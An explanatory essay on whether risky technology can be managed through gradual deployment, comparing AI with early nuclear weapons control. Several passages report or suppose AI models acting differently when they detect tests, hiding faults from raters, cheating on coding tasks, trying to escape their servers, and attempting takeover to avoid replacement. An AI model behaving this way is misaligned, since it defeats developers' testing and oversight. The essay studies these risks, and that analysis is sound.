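# Can technological risk be managed through gradual, controlled deployment? Nuclear weapons, AI and governance that adapts

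## What does it mean to manage a technology through gradual, controlled deployment?

Gradual deployment means putting a technology into use in steps, with a chance to stop or correct between steps. Drug testing has long worked this way. A company gives a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands, and a regulator can stop it from going further. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies call their version iterative deployment, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defends it as a way to learn from mistakes while the stakes are low.

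Nobody can foresee everything a new technology will do, so it seems sensible to try it on a small scale, find out what breaks, and fix that before going further. But this method works only if the early failures are small. Some people think this rules the method out for the most dangerous technologies, and that developers of advanced AI should stop. Others think that careful steps, under rules written to change as evidence comes in, can achieve most of what a stop would while sacrificing much less.

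Deployment has to be controlled as well as gradual, which means someone must review the results of each step and be able and willing to refuse the next. Cars spread gradually, over decades, but nobody had the power to decide at the end of each decade whether they should keep spreading. A failure is controllable if its harm is limited and the people responsible can stop or reverse it.

### Steps of capability, access and stakes

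A developer can increase a technology's capability in steps. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, each better than the last at producing text and following instructions. A developer can also widen access gradually without changing the technology. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to a limited group of approved developers and dropped the waiting list more than a year later. Users can also raise the stakes of the tasks they give the technology step by step. A hospital might let a model write appointment reminders, later let it summarise patients' records, and only after that ask it about doses.

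Limiting access, limiting stakes and increasing capability in small steps protect against different things. Limiting access reduces the number of people a fault can hurt, but it does little to prevent a harm that one user could cause alone, even if only a hundred people have access. Limiting stakes reduces the damage from each error, provided that users respect the limit. This is hard to ensure with a general-purpose model, which will answer questions about medication doses as readily as it writes reminders. Increasing capability in small steps reduces surprises, because if the new version resembles the old one, the lessons from the old one probably still apply.

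A company can also be gradual in one respect and abrupt in another. When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, the underlying model was a fairly modest advance on what developers could already use, but the release expanded access enormously.

### Where harm can arise in an AI model's life

For most products, deployment means the moment when customers get hold of them. An AI model can do harm well before that.

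- **Training.** The developer adjusts the model's weights, the very many numbers that determine its behaviour, first by having it predict text and then by rewarding it for completing tasks. Some of those tasks involve running code or using the internet, so a model may act on real computers if the developer has isolated it badly. The finished weights are also a file, and a thief can copy a file.
- **Testing.** The developer or an outside evaluator probes what the model can do, including things that nobody wants done. A test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack something, and a leak in the test environment turns the exercise into an attack.
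- **Internal use.** Employees put the model to work inside the company, perhaps with access to its code and its machines. Mistakes here can find their way into the next model.
- **Public release.** Customers reach the model through a service on the developer's computers, or the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A company can shut down a service. It cannot call back the copies of a published file.

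These stages overlap, since developers test models during training and keep using them internally after release. A company that releases its models in careful steps controls only part of the process, because the jump in capability happens in training. Delaying release postpones customers' exposure to a model that already exists. Anyone proposing gradual deployment, or a stop, therefore has to specify which stage they mean.

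### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why it is hard to time the control of a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that Collingridge starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. Someone must know that the technology has or will have them, and someone must be able to change the technology to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

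Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage but found it very hard to do anything about it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, gives the similar example of the internet, which began as a defence project and was expected by many people to have only good effects on democracy.

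Late change is so hard because of what Collingridge calls entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the successful one, so changing it means changing many. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling draw out two further obstacles from his work that later writers tend to neglect. Competition between firms or states narrows the options, because rivals try to get further along the same path and stop looking at others. Experts with a stake in the technology also shield it from criticism.

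Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct at little expense. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He called a decision corrigible if a mistake can be found quickly and at little expense, and if the mistake's costs are small and quick to remove. Genus and Stirling explain that this means keeping several technical options alive, choosing those with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and favouring many small units over a few large ones. It also means distrusting projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge's own examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. A society that keeps its options open in this way gives up economies of scale.

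Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as arguing that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take incrementally. On that reading, his argument supports gradual deployment where correction is possible, but is a reason to leave the technology alone where it isn't.

Croy objects that corrigibility, Collingridge's remedy, requires forecasts that Collingridge says are impossible. Corrigibility costs money, and developers have to decide how much to spend on it. But in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money is wasted. And when a problem is pressing, a less flexible route may be more reasonable. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it.

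Both have a point. Without some forecast of the harm, nobody can say how much is worth giving up to keep a technology reversible. But people can often tell in advance whether a particular step is reversible. A developer knows before publishing a model's weights, for example, that it will never get them back. Croy argues that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Croy's fairly moderate conclusion is that a society should make sure at least some of the alternatives it develops are corrigible.

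The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a study of the dilemma in practice, lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the kinds of issue that have tended to be harder to manage. General-purpose AI seems to fit that description rather well.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Collingridge wanted to limit the damage from mistakes. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, went further and argued that safety depends on making them. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, attacked the idea that nobody should introduce a technology without a guarantee against harm. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote, and requiring people to know the outcome beforehand would forbid anything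 new and would have blocked the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and find the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults in place.

Nine years later, Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety*, which contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. In the book's fourth chapter, *Anticipation versus resilience*, he defines anticipation as an effort by a central authority to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for instance by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, as when a biomedical industry can create new drugs for new diseases. Trial and error builds resilience, whereas anticipation taken too far becomes trial without error.

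The main argument for resilience is that people can imagine far more dangers than ever occur, so a society that guards against all of them spends most of its resources on dangers that never occur. Wildavsky adds in his letter that the expense of so much prevention drives out small producers and concentrates activity in large organisations, which makes unexpected events more likely to be catastrophic.

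*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review that cites the book page by page, reports that Wildavsky does prefer anticipation when change is highly predictable and much is known about what to do about it. If only one of these conditions is met, he still wants more resilience and less anticipation, because preventive measures may then do more harm than good.

This limit depends only on knowledge, regardless of how large the harm would be. Taken alone, it would have us rely on resilience against a vast danger that nobody can predict well, which is where that strategy looks least safe. But elsewhere in the book, Wildavsky assumes that errors stay small. In passages that Short quotes, he advises that "one must sample the unknown in small doses" and describes what he calls the rule of sacrifice, by which the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. A market,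 for example, stays healthy because individual firms can fail. This reasoning no longer holds if the failure of one part can destroy the whole, and Wildavsky says that backups work only as long as they do not fail together with the thing they back up.

His earlier writing comes closer to the problem of irreversible harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagine a society which believes that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. Such a society, they say, would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In a letter the following year, Wildavsky likewise proposed guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. He nonetheless rejects any extra margin of caution for the worst outcomes. He argues that a proper assessment has already weighed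 each outcome's probability and awfulness, so anyone who then adds "let's be conservative" is counting the same fear twice. This is a good argument when the probabilities are meaningful, but it is much weaker for an event that has never happened, because nobody knows how probable it is.

Short criticizes Wildavsky on different grounds, for counting benefits and harms in total while saying little about who gets which. People who could be harmed by someone else's errors may find little comfort in what society learns from those errors.

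Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, applies Wildavsky's argument to AI. He wants the law to permit experiments by default and to deal with most harms afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection, because he expects most failures of algorithms to be mundane and hard to foresee. But he makes an exception for harms that are, among other things, irreversible or catastrophic, and he includes autonomous weapons in it. So even a committed defender of trial and error accepts that some trials should not take place. People still disagree about which technologies belong in the exception and who has to show it. Thierer says that critics must prove the risk, which is a demanding standard if only the disaster itself would prove it conclusively.

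### When an error may be irreversible

The alternative to gradual deployment is to halt development or deployment, either for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. Gradual deployment also includes points where it could stop, so the two approaches differ mostly in what happens by default. In gradual deployment, the next step goes ahead unless someone finds a reason against it, whereas a conditional halt continues until someone shows that the condition has been met. A halt with a fixed end date is a hybrid, because work resumes on that date whether or not anyone has learned anything.

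A society that halts a technology because it cannot risk a mistake also gives up what it would have learned from its mistakes. Wildavsky writes that anticipation has to draw on experience or theory, and "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left". Research on weaker systems may provide some of the missing experience, but only if those systems resemble the dangerous one closely enough.

The question is what to do when an error may be irreversible and nobody can say with confidence which step would cause it. Nuclear weapons are the usual test case because nuclear war is one of the clearest examples of such an error. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but people still disagree about how much of that is due to controls and how much to luck.

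## When can early failures reveal a danger safely?

People who want to release AI in steps are betting that it will fail in small ways before large ones. OpenAI has defended this bet since at least 2023, and its argument depends on a belief about how AI progresses.

### OpenAI's argument from continuity

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed deploying weaker AI systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience of real use. He also argued that a gradual transition would give governments time to make rules, and the public time to work out what it wants, while the stakes were still fairly low.

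Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh its benefits, for instance because deployment helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race. He did not say how to tell when that point had been reached.

Two years later, OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive. If it arrives in one sudden leap, developers can only rehearse for it, and it makes sense to treat today's systems more cautiously than they seem to deserve. If AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI says that it used to hold the first view and now holds the second, on which deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

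Harm can rise suddenly even when capability grows smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and a model must complete all of them. If it completes each step half the time, the whole attack succeeds about once in a thousand tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about one time in three. People who tracked only successful attacks would be surprised by this increase, but they could have seen it coming by measuring the individual steps. Smooth growth in capability therefore does help people who know what to measure.

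The size of the steps also matters. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Robert Trager, a co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought the method works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. Trager doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Altman's essay gives some reason to share this doubt, since he expected AI to speed up its own development and the last stages of the transition to go quickly. OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

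### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 account also revived an old dispute by using GPT-2 as its example of caution suited to a world of sudden leaps. The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared misuse of the larger ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the release of the medium version to May, the large one to August and the largest to November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, presents the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes the researchers as saying they would use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones.

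At least on paper, OpenAI could have stopped before releasing the largest version of GPT-2. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, warned that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could change the plan to release the largest. Neither did, and when that last version came out, *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that the company could not be aware of every threat.

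Many academic researchers thought OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was overblown, and Nolan recalls that some suspected a publicity stunt. Others rebuilt the model. CSET describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. A company can control how it releases its own model, but a rival may release a similar one sooner.

The GPT-2 case therefore shows that a developer can release a model in stages and check for problems between them. It is much weaker evidence that the stages would have caught a serious danger, because none turned up. People may have misused the model where OpenAI could not see, but more likely it was too weak to be worth misusing, since its text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably.

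Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about GPT-2, objected to the 2025 account of its release. Nolan reports that he called the staged release an early case of iterative deployment and said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a leap. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the account implied that "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them, and that a developer without such evidence should keep releasing models.

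The wording gives Brundage some support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI called its old caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The company's page now has "outsized" instead. OpenAI also writes in the same document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which is hardly a demand for overwhelming evidence. But Brundage's point applies to gradual deployment generally. When going ahead is the default, the method depends on how strong a reason for stopping has to be, because a developer with a high enough standard will never stop, however many stages there are.

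### Five conditions for learning safely

A failure has to pass through several stages before it makes anything safer, and the process can break down at each of them. Early failures teach safely only if:

1. they come before the catastrophe;
2. people notice them;
3. their harm stays contained;
4. they resemble the later danger closely enough for the lesson to carry over;
5. people act on them in time.

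Although it killed three astronauts, the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967 met these conditions reasonably well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting advanced AI development, discuss it in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fire broke out on the ground, during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component and traced the probable cause to wiring with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of NASA's seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded.

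NASA's Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives the most likely explanation, which is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. No smaller explosion came first, so the first failure that anyone on the ground could see was the loss of the probe.

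Leaded petrol, which Collingridge also mentioned, caused harm early enough, but nobody noticed it for a long time. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, uses this example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Lead made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have shown its effect on people. A test for that would have needed to expose a large population for decades, which is what ordinary use did.

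Wentworth also imagines a failure that nobody could contain. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works, and its owner posts the plans online without asking whether the generator could be turned into a bomb. By the time someone else works out that it can, the plans are widely available. Containment can also fail when an error damages the means of correcting errors. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Engineers could repair it by radio until 1982, when a software update meant to protect its battery overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact.

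The lesson of an early failure may not fit the later danger, as happened with the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. France had learned from the First World War, and Yudkowsky thinks the forts would easily have held in that war. French planners judged that an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. In May 1940 the Germans came through it faster than the French could respond.

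Yudkowsky and Soares cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a case of governments failing to act. Experts still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the possibility alone should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unhindered. Even someone who doubts that a ban was the right response may find it striking that so little changed after millions of deaths.

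Some of these conditions conflict. The easiest way to contain a failure is to test a weak system in an artificial setting, but a failure there is less like the danger people are worried about. Small failures are also easier to miss or dismiss. So a developer can't satisfy the conditions one at a time, and the main objections to learning from AI failures come from this conflict.

### Problems that testing does not show

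Wentworth starts from the ordinary engineering loop, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails. People in the field are already familiar with two such cases, a sudden jump in capability and an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks simpler failures deserve at least as much attention.

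Wentworth's main example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers learn to write software that fails silently. Customers have as many problems as before, but the executive sees fewer of them. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, works in much the same way. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. This removes faults that the raters see and favours faults that they overlook. The model doesn't need to be cunning for this to happen, so it can happen with quite weak systems.

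The argument helps show where to look for trouble, but it does not establish how likely that trouble is. Training on human ratings hides some faults but also fixes real ones, and developers can iterate on their methods for finding hidden faults, for example by studying a model's internal workings. Wentworth raises the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century technology. That is fair, but his case then depends on how dangerous future AI will be as well as on how well people hide errors.

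*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers a more hopeful case. A developer has a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations similar to its training, and tries to iterate carefully towards one that accepts correction in all situations. The essay still describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have made the worry about hidden faults more concrete. Researchers have repeatedly found that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test, and in several experiments models misbehaved less often when they had reached that conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported such results for their own models. The effect varies considerably,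 and a model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. Still, a falling rate of misbehaviour in tests could mean either that the model has fewer faults or that it has got better at recognising tests.

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, a clean test record would prove less than people might expect. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

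A 1% bound on the failure rate may be good enough for a chatbot that occasionally gives a bad recipe. But a service that handles ten million requests a day could fail 100,000 times a day within that bound. Even at one failure in a million, it would fail ten times a day, which would be far too often if each failure helped someone make a weapon.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and are run under the same conditions as later use. Three hundred versions of nearly the same question provide much less evidence than 300 different ones. Yudkowsky makes the point about conditions using space probes, for which engineers cannot get statistical guarantees because no test on Earth reproduces the whole flight. Nobody can run 3 million trials of a possible catastrophe at full stakes, so testers have to simulate the stakes, and a capable model may detect the simulation.

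Engineers in other fields don't rely on counting failures alone. To certify a bridge, they draw on their knowledge of why its parts hold, and they test those parts. AI developers understand their models poorly at present, which limits how far they can do the same.

### The first attempt that has to succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares think this lack of understanding is fatal. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to their book, they divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Developers have to align the AI (give it goals compatible with human survival) before this point, while people can still survive a failed test, and the alignment then has to hold afterward.

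Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a co-worker named Bob whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first try him out as the mock dictator of your town, but Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour tells you little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it has a real chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to be fooled differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity. To predict the stronger AI's behaviour from tests on the weaker one, developers would need a theory of how AI minds change as they grow, and they could not test that theory in the conditions that matter.

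Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that they can learn about alignment before then, and says Yudkowsky often conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Christiano argues that researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures and study in advance whether a model changes its behaviour to deceive them. He also expects developers to keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, so their methods need not work across one drastic jump in ability.

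Christiano is less hopeful about institutions. A company can probably build a profitable product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve alignment before going on. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He rejects the sharp division into before and after. Bob would be a long series of Bobs who worked first as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as mayors, with real consequences at every stage. For the disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. He expects failures to grow in size, and thinks that if humanity ends badly, it will have missed many chances to prevent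 it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moving gradually does not remove the gap between failures people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observers. He argued that lessons from the first kind would still have to apply to the second. Another commenter described how the gap could stay wide even with steady progress. Suppose AIs can reliably hide bad intentions at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only AIs that hide their intentions poorly, and would have to hope the results also applied to AIs that hide them well.

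There is still reason to expect some warnings. An AI that expects its developer to replace it might attempt a takeover with only a small chance of success, because it would not get a better chance later. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first point, if there ever is one, when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, roughly the ability to take control if they choose to. He stresses that people can learn from failures that fall short of this, including takeover attempts they catch.

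By 2026 Yudkowsky had stated his position more clearly. He writes that earlier probes taught NASA something, and that without them the Mars Observer might have failed sooner, but that they did not teach NASA enough. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter argued that the dispute is about whether developers will learn enough, since everyone agrees they will learn something. Another complained that the essay does not say how much of the lesson would carry over for AI.

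I think both commenters have identified the real disagreement, but historical analogies cannot settle it. The Mars Observer and the Maginot Line show that sincere, expensive preparation can fall short, but not how often it does, and some space probes work the first time. The opposite argument has a similar weakness, because steady progress so far cannot show that the lessons will still apply once an AI has a real chance to take control.

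### A model of warning and response

Part of the disagreement is about time. Another participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay compared the problem to steering a system that is drifting off course, where the outcome depends on whether the controller can correct it faster than it drifts. The small model below illustrates this idea with invented numbers.

Suppose warnings arrive at random at an average rate of w a year and catastrophes at a rate of c a year. A warning is a failure or near miss that shows the danger before it is realised. After the first warning people need T years to respond, and their fix works with probability q. Three things then have to go right:

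- A warning has to come first. When both kinds of event arrive at random, the chance of this is w/(w+c), the share of warnings among all events.
- No catastrophe may happen during the T years of the response, which has a chance of e^(−cT).
- The fix has to work, which has a chance of q.

Multiplying them gives the chance of being warned first and fixing the problem in time:

q × w/(w+c) × e^(−cT)

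With two warnings a year, a response time of two years and a 70% chance that the fix works, the result is about 0.67 if catastrophes come once in 50 years on average (c = 0.02). It falls to about 0.21 if they come once in two years (c = 0.5). The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the starting case | c = 0.02 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Twice as many warnings (w = 4) | 0.67 | 0.23 |
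| Response in half the time (T = 1) | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| No danger during the response, because of a complete halt | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Another attempt, after a new warning, whenever a fix fails | 0.93 | 0.23 |

When catastrophes are rare, the chance to try again helps more than any other measure. Wildavsky had this case in mind when he praised trial and error. When catastrophes are frequent, there is seldom time for further attempts, so they add almost nothing. Extra warnings hardly help either. A halt during the response helps far more, and combining it with further attempts would raise the result to about 0.74. This is a reason to combine gradual deployment with a readiness to stop after a warning, at least if the halt covers every developer who could cause the catastrophe.

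The model keeps both rates constant, although c would probably rise as AI becomes more capable. It treats warnings and catastrophes as independent, but an AI that hides its faults would produce few warnings just when the danger was greatest. It assumes that people recognise a warning at once, and it uses q to cover whether the warning resembles the danger instead of modelling this separately. It also ignores the harm that warnings themselves cause. Nobody knows the true values of w and c for advanced AI, and disagreements about gradual deployment are often about c.

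### Weak responses and false reassurance

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will respond to early failures quickly or fix them well. They argue that warnings will probably be unclear, because an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Models have already cheated on programming tasks and, in laboratory settings, tried to escape from the servers that host them. But observers could always say that the experiment was contrived or that the behavior occurred only occasionally.

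They also compare AI companies unfavourably with aviation. After a plane crash, American investigators work through hundreds of pages of data until they know what failed. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. In the model's terms, this would mean a quick response with a low q. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in August 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026 led developers to pause some of their work. Their point about diagnosis has held up better than their description of the public reaction as a collective shrug, which now looks too strong.

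People could also draw the wrong lesson from a large disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that people should prepare their response before the warning comes. Someone who favours gradual deployment can fully accept this conclusion, which is a good reason to decide in advance which failures would stop the next release and who would have the power to stop it.

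Near misses are particularly easy to misread because they end well. NASA saw foam break off the space shuttle's fuel tank and strike the craft on many flights that returned safely. Each safe return looked like evidence that the shuttle could withstand the strikes, and NASA's managers came to regard them as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts.

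Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people will also get used to AI failures, so that the first escape attempt makes the news but a later, more competent one attracts little attention. But a near miss can be reassuring if a safeguard stopped the accident as its designers intended and would probably do so again. If the accident failed to happen only because an AI was clumsy or a piece of foam hit a stronger part of a space shuttle's wing, the near miss is a warning, and people who count it as a success will be less careful next time. Investigators often cannot tell which kind of near miss occurred, as the history of nuclear false alarms also shows.

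## Were controls on nuclear weapons built gradually, and did they work?

Governments developed restraints on nuclear weapons gradually, over about fifty years, but the weapons went from first test to first use in three weeks. People sometimes cite nuclear weapons as proof that humanity can live with a terrible technology by improving its controls over time, but this confuses how the weapons came into use with how governments later restrained them.

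### From the first test to the hydrogen bomb

Scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, tested the first one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. The test covered only the plutonium design used at Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium in a simpler mechanism, which its designers trusted so much that they never exploded one before the attack.

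In June 1945 a group of the project's scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed showing the bomb to the world on uninhabited land before any military use. A panel of senior physicists that included Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The government was using the bomb to win the war, so it had little interest in what it might learn from a smaller step.

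The arsenals that followed grew over time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern the bomb, reports fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. But nobody had the power to review each step and stop both sides from taking the next. American scientists came closest in October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, when an official committee chaired by Oppenheimer advised against one of the largest steps, developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950 and ordered the work to continue, largely because the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. The United States tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a weapon that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

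### What an international authority would have owned

Governments were warned early about a nuclear arms race, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to early control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In 1946 the danger was plain and only a handful of bombs existed, which is about as close as a technology ever comes to meeting both of Collingridge's conditions.

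The most detailed attempt to use this opportunity came from five consultants to the US State Department. Historians call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the diplomat Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban would not work. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their materials and methods, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They also argued that capable scientists would not want a job that consisted of policing, and that inspectors could hardly look for a kind of plant they did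 not know existed.

The consultants proposed to change who owned the plants. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would:

- own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries;
- build and operate every plant that made material suitable for bombs;
- carry out all research on atomic explosives;
- license countries to run research reactors, make radioactive isotopes and eventually generate power, and inspect this work lightly.

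This would make violations much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and enough warning to respond.

Barnard and colleagues also wanted what people now call adaptive regulation, rules that come with a plan for revising them as evidence arrives. They expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous activities, so the Authority would have to keep re-examining that line and do its own research to know where to draw it.

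The consultants' own technical judgements show why this was wise. They thought the Authority could safely lease reactor fuel after "denaturing" it, which meant adding another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs, though they admitted that a determined country might reverse the process. Zaidi and Dafoe report that other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical and that it never worked as the consultants had hoped. The consultants also wrote that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb six years later. That second error would have mattered less, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs.

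The consultants were least definite about the order of steps. Control of raw materials had to come first, followed by production plants and finally explosives, and the United States would release its secrets in roughly the same order. They left open when the United States would stop making bombs. They assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway, a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw.

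### Why the Soviet Union refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with little knowledge of atomic matters, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June. Baruch kept the international authority but wanted swift and serious penalties for five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating material for one, seizing the authority's property, wilfully obstructing its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence or against its terms. The Soviet Union and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto penalties, but Baruch wanted no veto in these cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system was working.

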